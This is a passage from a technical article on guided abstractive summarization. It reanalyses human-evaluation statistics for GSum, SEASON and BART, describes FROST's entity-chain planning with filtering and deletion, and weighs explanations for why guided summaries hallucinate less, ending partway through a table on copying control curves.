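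| GSum against BART | Faithfulness | +8 | +2.7 | 0.8 |
| SEASON against BART | Faithfulness | +4 | +1.3 | 0.4 |
| SEASON against BART | Informativeness | +5 | +1.7 | 0.6 |
| GSum against BART | Informativeness | −26 | −8.8 | −2.8 |
| GSum against SEASON | Informativeness | −31 | −10.4 | −3.4 |

Neither guided system is measurably more faithful than BART. The 95% confidence interval for GSum's advantage runs from 4 points worse to 9 points better. Pooling the two guided systems gives a share only 2 points above BART's (z = 0.7). If all four kinds of summary were equally faithful, chance would spread their votes at least this widely about 72% of the time (chi-squared test). The votes are as compatible with guidance having no effect as with it making summaries more faithful.

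GSum's deficit on informativeness is much harder to attribute to luck. Equally informative systems would produce a gap of 26 votes only about once in 200 comparisons. The result still calls for some caution, because four summaries and three questions allow 18 comparisons, and roughly 8% of such sets would contain at least one gap this unlikely by chance.

### Votes that depend on one another

The z-test assumes the 297 votes are independent, but three people voted on each summary, and all three are likely to notice if it leaves out the story's central fact. For m votes per summary with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and z shrinks by the square root of that factor.

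Wang and colleagues don't report how well their annotators agreed. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), people rated how well CNN/Daily Mail summaries captured the article's key points, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22. If ρ is about 0.22 here too, z for GSum's informativeness deficit falls from 2.8 to 2.4. It would drop below 1.96 if ρ exceeded about 0.54.

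A second dependence works in the other direction. All the systems summarized the same articles, and each annotator judged all four summaries of an article. A confusing article or a harsh annotator lowers every system's score, and subtracting one score from another cancels this shared effect. A test that ignores the pairing usually understates the evidence for a difference.

The standard test for paired results of this kind is McNemar's, according to Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of how often experiments in language processing are too small. It uses only the cases where the two systems got different verdicts:

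z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of times an annotator favoured only GSum's summary, and c the number of times an annotator favoured only BART's. The published totals give b − c but only set limits on b + c. On faithfulness, b − c is 8. BART received 69 unfavourable votes and GSum 61, so b + c is at most 130 and z is at least 0.7. For z to reach 1.96, b + c could be no more than 16, so annotators would have to have given both systems the same verdict at least 281 times out of 297, which is very unlikely for two different texts. On informativeness, the same reasoning puts the size of z at 2.6 or more.

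Neither correction deals with the annotators' personal tastes. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated studies with 100 articles and three judgments per summary in which all the systems were equally good. When the same three people judged every summary, the usual tests found a difference in about 40% of the simulated studies instead of the intended 5%. One person's dislike of a system's style then affects a third of its votes. With 60 annotators, the error rate was about three percentage points above the intended 5%.

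Wang and colleagues report that three different people judged each article, but not how many people took part in total. Steen and Markert found the same omission in 58 of the 95 evaluations they surveyed. Their simulation used ratings of coherence and repetition, so the exact error rates may not apply to yes/no votes. Still, if only a few people did most of the voting, the informativeness result is weaker than its z of 2.8 suggests.

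### How many votes the faithfulness gap would need

Suppose GSum really is 2.7 points more faithful than BART. The number of votes per system that would detect this gap 80% of the time is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3416 / 0.000726 ≈ 3,700

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap (the power) at 80%. At three votes per article, 3,700 votes would take about 1,230 articles, 12 times as many as in the study. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,030 votes, and a gap of 9 points about 290. If the votes were independent, the study was large enough to detect a difference of about 9 points on faithfulness.

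Card and colleagues warn against using the result of a finished experiment to calculate the power it had. The observed gap is partly due to chance, and the true gap may be larger, smaller or reversed. The figure of 3,700 is useful only for planning a new study of a gap this size.

Small evaluations are the norm in this field. In a survey of papers from a 2019 conference, Card and colleagues found that the most common design was three people rating 100 items. When they simulated such studies with typical amounts of disagreement, the studies could reliably detect only differences of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues found that, for systems one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall on CNN/Daily Mail, an evaluation with 100 articles had about a 20% chance of finding a difference, and one with 500 articles had about a 50% chance.

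Significant differences in a small study also tend to be overestimates, because only large estimates reach significance. GSum's true informativeness deficit, if there is one, is therefore probably smaller than 8.8 points.

A larger study could collect one judgment on each of many articles instead of several on each of a few. Steen and Markert show that this ranks systems more reliably for the same total number of judgments. The CNN/Daily Mail test set has 11,490 articles, so 3,700 judgments per system could each come from a different article.

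### GSum's lower-case text and longer summaries

The GSum summaries that Dou and colleagues supplied for the evaluation were in lower case, with every word reduced to its dictionary form. For example, "the drivers revealed their tips" would become "the driver reveal their tip". Wang and colleagues note that this hurt GSum's fluency score, which was 27%, about 59 points below BART's. They give no similar warning when they compare its informativeness score with the others.

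Garbled text probably also reduces a summary's votes on informativeness. Liu and colleagues asked annotators to rate the summaries of 12 systems without seeing the article, and also to rate how well the summaries captured the article's key points. The systems' average scores on the two ratings had a correlation of 0.93. In a smaller comparison of four annotators, a person's ratings without the article predicted their own key-point ratings better (0.40) than other people's key-point ratings did (0.19). Annotators seem to judge informativeness partly by how a summary reads, which would put GSum at a disadvantage unrelated to its guidance.

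The effect on faithfulness is harder to guess. Dictionary forms remove tense and number, which may hide some errors. Annotators who struggle with a text may also vote more or less at random.

GSum's summaries were also longer, averaging 72.0 words, compared with 60.7 for BART, 59.0 for SEASON and 54.8 for the references. The likely cause is the guidance, since GSum receives MatchSum extracts that are about as long as its summaries. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 77.6 words in GSum's summaries and 75.0 in the extracts. Their average for BART was 71.0 words, much higher than in the other study, so the size of the gap depends on which BART outputs researchers use.

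Annotators usually rate longer summaries higher. Among the 12 systems, average length had a correlation of 0.88 with the key-point rating. GSum's extra 11 words should therefore have helped it on informativeness, but it still lost by 26 votes. This makes the damaged text a more plausible explanation, though GSum may still have chosen worse content.

Liu and colleagues provide a useful check because all the system outputs they collected use ordinary upper and lower case. They split the reference summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles into single facts, such as "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar" in a football report, and three annotators checked whether each fact appeared in each system's summary. GSum's summaries contained 44.5% of the facts and BART's contained 38.8%.

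The researchers also computed a version that penalizes summaries longer than the reference. It multiplies the score of a summary L times as long as the reference by e^((1 − L)/2), so a summary that is 40% too long loses 18% of its score. With this penalty, GSum still led, 34.9 to 32.3. The researchers did not test SEASON.

These results point the opposite way from the yes/no votes, but the two methods measure different things. The facts come from the reference, and readers may care about other facts. Liu and colleagues compared four models and found that GPT-3, an early large language model, had the highest key-point rating (3.76 out of 5) but included the smallest share of the reference's facts (27%). GSum may therefore include more of what the journalist chose without seeming more informative to readers. The evidence doesn't establish that GSum's guidance made its summaries less informative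 than BART's.

### Two sample articles

Wang and colleagues print summaries of two articles to illustrate how guidance affects content. They chose examples that show SEASON's strengths, which can illustrate how errors arise but not how often they occur. They print the GSum summaries in normal case.

| Summary | Taxi article: words | Texting article: words | Texting article: reference's three points included |
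|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 45 | 53 | 2 |
| GSum | 94 | 60 | 1 |
| SEASON | 22 | 73 | 3 |
| Reference | 24 | 67 | 3 |

In the taxi article, the writer Danielle Page asks New York cab drivers for relationship advice. The reference and SEASON summaries each cover this in one sentence. BART adds a sentence about the drivers, many of them married, sharing tips and anecdotes. GSum includes both sentences, adds that Page hoped to find the key to a successful union, and uses another 39 words to describe a driver named Michael, who puts his wife's happiness above his own.

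A fixed number of highlights suits this story badly because the story has one main fact followed by a list of tips, none clearly more important than the others. Page's *We Asked 10 New York City Cab Drivers*, which appears to be her own write-up of the interviews, includes ten tips. Sal, 66, remembers sharing a hot dog with his wife at Coney Island, and Alex, 49, recommends accepting who a partner becomes when they change. GSum is given three highlighted sentences, so it has to include something besides the main fact.

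Wang and colleagues present the extra detail as a fault, and GSum's summary does score lowest on ROUGE. With the F1 formula used for GSum's oracle sentences, ROUGE-1 against the reference is 0.70 for SEASON, 0.52 for BART and 0.36 for GSum. But GSum's summary contains everything in the other two systems' summaries, so an annotator who answers the informativeness question literally has no reason to reject it. This article can therefore explain a poor ranking for GSum, but not a lost informativeness vote.

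The texting article shows how a longer summary can leave out more. The reference covers the 7% fall in hospitalizations, the five states without a full ban, and the mistakes of older drivers. SEASON includes all three points, and BART includes the first two. GSum includes only the fall in hospitalizations. It uses seven extra words to say that the comparison is with states without restrictions, then states that drivers aged 25 to 40 are the most likely to have a texting-related accident. GSum's highlights probably missed the other two points.

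Counting the reference's points is unfair to GSum in one respect. The study measured the 7% fall in hospitalizations against states with no bans, as CBS News' report on the same research, *Texting while driving*, explains. GSum is the only one of the four summaries to mention this comparison. Without it, a reader might assume that hospitalizations simply fell by 7%.

GSum's claim about accidents is more doubtful. CBS News quotes the head of an association of state highway safety agencies, who called adults between 25 and 40 "the biggest offenders", meaning they text while driving the most. If the Daily Mail article used the same remark, GSum turned a statement about behaviour into one about accidents.

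Both SEASON and the reference attribute SEASON's extra point, the finding about older drivers, to "the study", which a reader will take to be the Texas A&M study of hospitalizations. The finding seems to come from separate research announced in Wayne State University's *Older drivers more likely to lose control while texting* (2014). Including it would still count in SEASON's favor in a fact-by-fact comparison with the reference.

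All four summaries also state that the fall occurred in 45 states. Vital Record's *Public health research shows bans on texting reduce hospitalizations*, a news release from Texas A&M, says the study covered 19 states, some of them without bans. According to CBS News, 45 is the number of states that banned texting for all drivers when the story came out. All three systems worked from the article and made the same error, so the article itself probably contained it. If so, the claim is faithful to the article but false, and annotators who compared the summaries with the article would have been right to accept it.

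### Why the reference summaries scored low

Annotators judged the human-written references less informative than BART's summaries by 28 votes and less fluent by 40. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance (z = 3.0 and 4.0). On faithfulness, the references trailed BART by only 3 votes, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Wang and colleagues suggest that writing and judging summaries are both subjective, so readers may not prefer what editors write. They add that annotators could not tell the human writer from the machine. The study didn't ask annotators to guess who wrote each summary, so it doesn't test this claim. The annotators also rated the references differently from the machine summaries.

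The format of the references explains some of the difference, since bullet points don't always read well when joined into a paragraph. On a seven-point scale, annotators in Steen and Markert's study gave the references 4.33 for coherence and BART's summaries 5.25. The references scored 6.14 for avoiding repetition and BART's summaries 5.85, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In contrast, *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language* (2020) used the first paragraphs of news articles as references, and its eight referees found these much more readable than the machine summaries. The referees scored the references lower for accuracy, apparently because the opening paragraphs contained true facts that the rest of the article didn't mention. They judged only ten articles, but the result suggests that the low fluency comes from joining bullet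 points rather than from human writing in general.

Bullet points can also depend on the headline or the article for context. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) describes references that reported an event without naming the people involved. A few were also wrong, including one that gave "three months" as the time between two incidents when the article reported only that they had occurred within several months.

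Length also matters, because the references are the shortest of the four kinds of summary. In a comparison with large language models, Liu and colleagues found that annotators liked the references least of all the summaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, the references scored 2.94 for key points when annotators had the article, compared with 3.52 for BART. When annotators didn't have the article, and so couldn't know what was missing, the references still scored lower, at 2.85 compared with 3.58.

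Length isn't the whole explanation, however. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators preferred the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles to the references, and those sentences still scored modestly higher after the researchers adjusted for length. Some references contained information that the annotators couldn't find in the article and took to be invented. In an example from Durmus and colleagues' news data, the article mentions only a "Ms Wood", but the reference adds her first name, Leanne, and her position as leader of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. A reference with additions like these would lose votes on the faithfulness question even when the additions are true.

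The references also differ from the summaries people write when asked for one. *References Matter* (2025) compared the CNN/Daily Mail references and the outputs of many models with ten summaries per article written by crowd workers. On measures of word overlap, the references matched the crowd workers' summaries less well than all the models' outputs did, in every case but one. On BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words, the references scored about as well as the outputs of large language models. The references therefore differ from the crowd workers' summaries more in wording than in meaning, which affects any ROUGE score that relies on them.

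## Planning a summary from names, dates and numbers

GSum and SEASON both use an extra component that picks out the important parts of the article before the decoder starts writing. FROST has no such component because its decoder first lists the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, then writes the summary. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) call this list an entity chain in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*. The chain is ordinary text, so a program or a person can change it before the decoder writes the summary.

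### How the model learns to plan

Let x be the article, c the chain and y the summary. FROST learns to make the chain and the summary probable together:

log p(c, y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c, x)

The first term trains the decoder to predict the chain from the article. The second term trains the same decoder with GSum's objective, using the chain as the guidance signal. FROST therefore needs no second encoder or separate keyword extractor.

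To make the training data, a program finds the entities in each reference summary, using a BERT-based tagger for names and text patterns for dates and numbers. It then puts them in front of the summary. One reference describes the film *Frozen* in two sentences, and the model has to produce this sequence:

1. a marker that opens the chain
2. the first sentence's entities: Frozen | Disney
3. a separator
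4. the second sentence's entities: Princess Anna | Kristoff | Snow Queen Elsa
5. a marker that opens the summary
6. the summary itself, with one sentence on the film's message and one on Anna's search for her sister Elsa

The model writes the chain for the whole summary before it writes the summary itself. Narayan and colleagues also tried planning one sentence at a time. On the CNN/Daily Mail validation articles, this scored 44.71 on ROUGE-1, compared with 45.70 for planning the whole summary and 45.01 for no planning. They argue that a full plan helps the model decide where each sentence should end.

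FROST scored 45.11 on the CNN/Daily Mail test set and 47.80 on XSum, compared with 44.05 and 47.56 for PEGASUS, the unguided model it builds on. With oracle chains, taken from the reference summaries, FROST scored 61.85 and 58.24. Its own chains therefore achieved about 6% of the gain from oracle chains on CNN/Daily Mail and 2% on XSum, less than the 16% for GSum's sentences and 19% for SEASON's bands. However, the oracle chains contain names and numbers that are not in the article, so no system could predict all of them from it.

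### Filtering the training data and editing the chain

Planning does not by itself train the model to be faithful. The model learns its entity chains from the reference summaries, and about 69% of XSum's test references contain at least one entity that isn't in the article. A model that imitates these references well will plan unsupported entities too. Narayan and colleagues therefore added two controls.

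Data filtering keeps only the training examples in which every entity in the reference summary also appears in the article. This cuts XSum's training set from 204,000 examples to 62,700. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) had proposed a similar filter shortly before.

Entity deletion needs no retraining and works on each new article as follows:

1. The model writes its chain as usual.
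2. A program deletes every entity, or part of an entity, that it can't find in the article.
3. The decoder continues from the shortened chain as if it had written that chain itself, and produces a new summary.

Deleting entities from the chain works because the summaries in the training data mention the entities in their chains, so the model learns to follow the chain closely. But it is not forced to, and can still write a name that is not in the chain.

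When an unsupported name or number is deleted from the chain, the decoder writes a new sentence around the remaining entities, so no replacement is needed. Replacing it in the finished summary can introduce a new error. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, replaced unsupported names and numbers in BART's XSum summaries with ones of the same type from the article. Among 95 changed summaries that annotators checked, the share judged faithful rose from 24% to 60%, but the share with intrinsic hallucinations rose from 2% to 29%. One corrected summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 39 instead of 87, because the article didn't state his age and the program had to pick some number.

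### How people rated the summaries

Narayan and colleagues split the XSum test set into 3,500 articles whose reference summaries mention only entities found in the article and 7,800 whose reference summaries mention at least one entity that is not. They drew 50 articles at random from each part. Three raters graded every summary for faithfulness, from 1 (fully unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful), and for overall quality, also from 1 to 5.

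The table gives results for the articles whose reference summaries contain entities absent from the article. The "entities found" column gives the percentage of the summary's entities that occur in the article. Entity agreement is the F1 score between the summary's entities and the reference's.

| System | Faithfulness | Overall quality | Entities found | Entity agreement | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
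| Unguided PEGASUS | 3.15 | 2.93 | 36% | 50.17 | 48.85 |
| Planning, learned in fine-tuning only | 3.11 | 2.85 | 32% | 51.31 | 48.74 |
| Planning, also learned in pretraining | 3.31 | 2.81 | 36% | 52.12 | 49.02 |
| Planning with deletion | 3.53 | 3.13 | 75% | 33.68 | 44.93 |
| Unguided, filtered data | 3.37 | 3.09 | 50% | 40.77 | 44.72 |
| Planning, filtered data | 3.55 | 3.16 | 49% | 39.10 | 44.28 |
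| Planning with deletion, filtered data | 3.85 | 3.46 | 83% | 31.17 | 42.93 |

Planning alone did not make the summaries clearly more faithful. It scored slightly below the unguided model in one version and slightly above it in the other, and in both versions about two-thirds of the entities in the summaries still did not appear in the article. Even with both controls, 17% did not appear there, so the decoder sometimes adds names that are not in the chain.

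Narayan and colleagues tested the differences at the 1% level, correcting for the number of comparisons. The system with both controls was significantly more faithful than the unguided model, but not than a planning system with either control alone. No other difference was significant, including the one between deletion (3.53) and the unguided model (3.15). The evidence is therefore firm only for the two controls combined.

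Deletion at least helped consistently, adding 0.22 points without filtering and 0.30 with it. *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (Narayan, Simões and colleagues, 2022) reports a second test on 50 XSum articles of the same difficult kind, scored from 1 to 4. The unguided model scored 2.52, FROST 2.63 and FROST with deletion 2.78. In both tests, deletion improved on FROST alone by about a twentieth of the scale's range.

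On the 3,500 other XSum articles, the unguided model scored 4.20, planning with deletion 4.09 and the system with both controls 4.41, but no difference was significant. Nobody can sort new articles into these two groups, because the sorting requires the reference summary. Weighted by group size, the ratings average about 3.5 for the unguided model and about 4.0 for the system with both controls.

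There was little to correct on CNN/Daily Mail. Even when the reference summary contained entities absent from the article, the unguided model scored 4.67 and the system with both controls scored 4.71.

### The Leahy example

One XSum article is the BBC's *Luke Leahy*, which reports that the English football club Walsall had signed the defender from Falkirk in Scotland. The reference summary, the report's opening sentence, gives his full name and the contract's length, two years. The body calls him only "Leahy" and does not give the contract's length, but it says that he joined on a free transfer after his old contract expired.

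| System | Player's name | Terms of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Luke Leahy | two-year contract |
| Unguided PEGASUS | Paddy Leahy | three-year deal |
| Planning | Liam Leahy | two-year deal |
| Planning with deletion | Leahy | free transfer |
| Planning, filtered data | Conor Leahy | undisclosed fee |
| Planning with deletion, filtered data | Leahy | undisclosed fee |

The planning model's chain was "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two". The program deleted "Liam" and "two" because neither occurs in the article. The summary became faithful because the decoder then ended the sentence with the free transfer, which the article supports, instead of the length of the contract.

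Deletion removed the wrong first name, but it also removed "Two", which was correct. Although this made the summary faithful, its ROUGE-1 overlap with the reference fell from 0.69 to 0.64, and its entity agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.50 if "Scottish Championship" counts as an entity.

All the models trained on filtered data invented an "undisclosed fee", including the best-rated system overall, which had both controls. The phrase contains no name, date or number, so it never appears in a chain and neither control can remove it. Filtering didn't stop the model from inventing a first name either.

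The wrong first names probably come from pretraining. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which an article gave only the surname of a football captain, Anderson. BART called him Gary, but his first name was Steven. When the researchers hid the first name and asked BART, before any training on summaries, to fill the gap from the full article, its suggestions included Craig and Gary, the names of well-known athletes. "Paddy", "Liam" and "Conor" look like the same kind of guess, since they are common Irish first names and Leahy is an Irish surname.

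### What the summaries lose

On the 7,800 difficult articles, deletion lowered entity agreement from 52.12 to 33.68 and ROUGE-1 from 49.02 to 44.93. On the 3,500 others, entity agreement rose from 63.03 to 64.41 and ROUGE-1 hardly changed (45.08 versus 44.97). The rise in entity agreement is partly expected, because the references for these articles contain only entities from the article, so an entity that the article lacks cannot match them. The results still show that rewriting the summary from a shorter chain does little other damage.

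The journalist also gave most of the details lost on the difficult articles, so they are usually true, but the model had guessed them without support from the article. Agreement counts only exact matches, which exaggerates the loss. If deletion shortens "Jean-Claude Juncker" to "Juncker", the summary still identifies the man but gets no credit for the name.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked 2,838 entities in BART's summaries of 800 XSum articles. The articles supported 68% of the entities. Another 16% were unsupported but true, 15% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and 2% misused material from the article. Deleting every unsupported entity would remove about one true detail for each one that is false or can't be confirmed.

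When a summary includes entities that the article doesn't mention, Cao and colleagues regard the true ones as useful background, such as Juncker's title of European Commission President, which was missing from one article. They penalize a model in training only for entities that a classifier labels false. The stricter definition of faithfulness counts both true and false additions as errors, and removing them doesn't reduce informativeness.

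Some of the loss is real, because the article can support an entity without containing the exact words. Chen and colleagues describe a summary that correctly says three fugitives were arrested, although the word "three" doesn't appear in the article. A program that searches the article for the word would delete the number.

A rough comparison suggests that this happens in about a fifth of the references that fail the word check. Chen and colleagues report unsupported names in 35.9% of 500 XSum references and unsupported numbers in 18.2%, so at most 54% contain either. The share that fails the word check is 69%, or 15 points higher. The true share may be smaller than a fifth, since Chen and colleagues worked from Maynez and colleagues' annotations, whose strict counting rule may miss some hallucinations.

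The quality ratings also suggest that the lost information matters less than the drop in entity agreement implies. A good summary had to be relevant, accurate, concise and fluent, and accuracy included agreement with background knowledge. Deletion raised the average rating from 2.81 to 3.13, which would be surprising if it had removed much that readers wanted. But the increase was not significant, and raters did not score informativeness separately.

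On CNN/Daily Mail, where far fewer references contain absent entities, deletion cost almost nothing, and ROUGE-1 went from 45.11 to 45.08.

### Later planning methods

Filtering discards more than two-thirds of XSum's training examples. Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues keep them all and label each with one of three codes for how many of the reference's entities occur in the article. To summarize a new article, they always use the code for the highest level. On XSum, the share of summary entities found in the article rose from 54% to 59%, compared with 70% for a filtered model. ROUGE-1 fell from 44.78 to 43.82, compared with 42.19 for the filtered model. In a sample of only 50 articles, four expert annotators judged 28% of the summaries faithful, up from 15% for BART.

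Composition Sampling, the method in the second human test above, uses chains to produce several different summaries of one article. It draws a chain at random from the model's likely ones, deletes unsupported entities from it and then writes the most probable summary for that chain. On XSum, these summaries scored 2.75 for faithfulness on the four-point scale, almost the same as FROST's single best summary with deletion. Summaries from an unguided model that chose each word at random from its likely candidates scored 2.00. But deletion makes the summaries more alike, and raters' scores for variety fell from 2.73 to 2.25.

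A chain lists entities but not how they are related. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues replaced the chain for one story about Lord Browne, BP's former boss, with "Brent Crude | Unions" to show that users can change the topic. The resulting summary cites "the former chief executive of the Unions", a post the model invented to connect the two entities. Checking each entity against the article would not catch this error.

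In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) plan summaries with question–answer pairs. Instead of listing "Ford" alone, the plan pairs it with the question "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" The most faithful version writes the pairs for one sentence, then the sentence, and repeats. A deletion step removes pairs whose questions the source can't answer.

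Another of their models planned with answers alone, much like FROST. In a summary of a *CSI* episode, it named "Jackpot's pretzels", a restaurant where the dead man had been eating, as the killer. The version that planned with full question–answer pairs identified the restaurant correctly.

The tests used long texts rather than news. Faithfulness in the table is the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment model classifies as supported by the source text. Informativeness measures how well another model answers questions about the reference summary when given the generated one.

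| Source texts | Faithfulness: no plan | Plan | Plan with deletion | Informativeness: no plan | Plan | Plan with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages answering a query | 82.5 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Web pages on one topic | 56.1 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 23.0 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| TV transcripts | 8.4 | 20.8 | 24.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Here planning alone improved faithfulness on an automatic measure, whereas it did not in FROST's ratings. It also lowered informativeness on both collections of web pages, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that planned summaries are more informative. Deletion barely reduced informativeness on the first collection, whose references stay close to the sources, but reduced it more on the other two, as it did with FROST.

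*Text-Blueprint* (2023) presents a web application based on these plans, in which users edit the questions and see the summary change. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) compares plans whose questions the model writes with plans whose questions it copies from the input.

*SPEER* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2024) uses entities to plan summaries of hospital stays. A small model marks the important entities in the patient's notes, and a large language model retrieves the ones it needs before writing each sentence. The planned entities come from the notes, so the plan needs no deletion step afterwards. On automatic measures, the summaries included more of the important entities and were more faithful than those of the unguided and guided baselines.

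Large language models can also plan without training. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) instructs a model to write highlights together with its summary, which improved the summaries of government reports and meeting transcripts. But making a model write more before the summary doesn't always help. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, summaries written with step-by-step reasoning prompts averaged 60.89 on an automatic measure of faithfulness across eight datasets, compared with 72.18 for a plain prompt.

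## Why guided summaries tend to be more faithful

Planning alone did little for FROST's faithfulness, whereas all four kinds of guidance improved GSum's. Guidance may therefore work in more than one way, and there are four main candidate explanations:

- Guidance taken from the article narrows what the decoder can write about, leaving it less room to stray.
- Guidance weakens the pull of phrases that are merely typical of news text.
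- Guided models copy more of the article, and copied text is rarely wrong.
- Some guided systems learn from filtered data, which contains fewer inventions to imitate.

All four explanations could be true at once. The copying explanation matters most, because if copying accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness, guidance is only a roundabout way of making a summarizer more extractive.

### Narrowing the topic

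Narrowing can only work if the model's words depend on the article in the first place. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, tested this for BART. At every word of a summary, they compared three models:

1. the complete summarizer, which reads the article
2. the same summarizer without the article, which sees only the summary so far
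3. BART before any training on summaries, also without the article

Each model gives every possible next word a probability. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). A word counted as language-model-like if both models without the article were within 0.5 of the complete summarizer, and as article-dependent if both were further away.

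On XSum, 69.6% of words depended on the article and 17.6% were language-model-like. Half of the language-model-like words were prepositions and determiners, which rarely cause factual errors. Guidance can therefore influence many of the words in a summary.

Xu and Durrett also gave the summarizer one article sentence at a time. On CNN/Daily Mail, a single sentence led the model to give its original choice a probability of at least 0.95 for three-quarters of the words. On XSum, the corresponding probability was only 0.69. Highlighting the right sentence thus gives the decoder nearly everything it needs on CNN/Daily Mail but less on XSum, which fits the pattern of GSum's ROUGE gains.

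However, a summary word can depend on the article even when the article doesn't support it. One XSum summary begins with "David Cameron". Without the article, the model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01 after "David". Adding the single word "minister" from the article raised this to 0.90. The article mentioned the office, but the name seems to have come from the model's training.

Narrowing also does little to prevent the model from combining facts wrongly. Another article reports that the horse Valegro will retire after the Rio Olympics. The model combined several sentences from the article and wrote that the rider, Charlotte Dujardin, was retiring. Highlighting those sentences would not have prevented the mistake, because the model had already drawn on the relevant ones.

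A guided model might also be more faithful because it names fewer people and places. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their system, which uses a code to request entities found in the article. Its summaries contained almost the same average number of entities as BART's, so it did not become more faithful by leaving names out.

### The pull of typical phrases

Some words in a summary come almost entirely from patterns the model learned in training. BART gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 after "Sadiq" without the article as input. About 0.5% of XSum's training summaries begin with a stock phrase about a series of letters from African journalists, and BART learned to reproduce it. Memorized wording of this kind made up only 2.1% of the words in Xu and Durrett's XSum analysis.

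*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) proposes that models favor text that is common in their training data when they are uncertain what to write next. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words. In the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, BART's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first word of a hallucination and 2.39 at supported words. Guidance should reduce this uncertainty by ruling out many of the things a summary could be about.

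A correlation doesn't show that habits cause the hallucinations, so they also tried to counteract the habits directly. When the entropy H reaches a threshold τ, their method scores each candidate word y as:

score(y) = log p(y | summary so far, article) − λ log p(y | summary so far)

The second term penalizes words that would be likely without the article, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is writing how many months the Harwick bridge will be closed. With the article, it gives "12" a probability of 0.20 and "14" a probability of 0.15. Without the article, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.001. With λ = 0.1, "12" scores −1.61 + 0.23 = −1.38 and "14" scores −1.90 + 0.69 = −1.21, so the model writes "14", the figure in the article.

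The penalty made little difference to BART. One automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The penalty lowered the scores of hallucinated and supported words by the same average amount (0.07), although it lowered the score of a hallucination's first word more (0.13). Typical phrases therefore seem to explain only a small part of BART's hallucinations, or this penalty is a poor way to suppress them.

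Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, refined the idea by penalizing words typical of the article's topic. They report better faithfulness on XSum, which suggests that the topic matters more than general frequency. Guidance names the topic too, so a keyword such as "election" might encourage a model to write whatever it has learned to write about elections.

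Copying may itself make a model rely less on what it has learned. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used 365 examples to train language models to prefer answers that copy heavily from a supplied text. They compared the models' word choices with and without the text and found that the trained models represented the text much as before but were less confident in their own knowledge. The experiments were on question answering, where the supplied text sometimes contradicts what the model has learned.

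### A control curve for copying

Ladhak and colleagues designed a test to separate copying from other improvements. They measured copying as the percentage of summary words taken from the article, which the literature calls "coverage". They sorted Gigaword's training examples by the coverage of the reference summary, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate BART model on each quarter, with no special measures to improve faithfulness.

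Three annotators judged whether the source supported each of 200 headlines per model. Faithfulness is the percentage of "supported" answers.

| Training data | Copied-word share | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.94 | 89.17 |

Joining the four points gives a control curve, which shows the faithfulness to expect from an ordinary model that copies a given amount. A method abstracts better only if it lies above the curve. Between two neighbouring points, (c₁, f₁) and (c₂, f₂), the expected faithfulness at copied-word share c is:

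f(c) = f₁ + (c − c₁) × (f₂ − f₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

They compared three methods with this curve. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, which often contain unsupported details. DAE trains only on the words that an automatic checker accepts. For each article, their own selector picks the most abstractive of the four control models' headlines that a checker classifies as faithful.

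Loss Truncation has a copied-word share of 79.55 and a faithfulness of 87.17. The curve gives 86.67 + 5.91 × 2.50 / 13.30 = 87.78 at that share, so Loss Truncation falls 0.61 points short. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

| System | Copied-word share | Faithfulness | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.14 | −3.8 |
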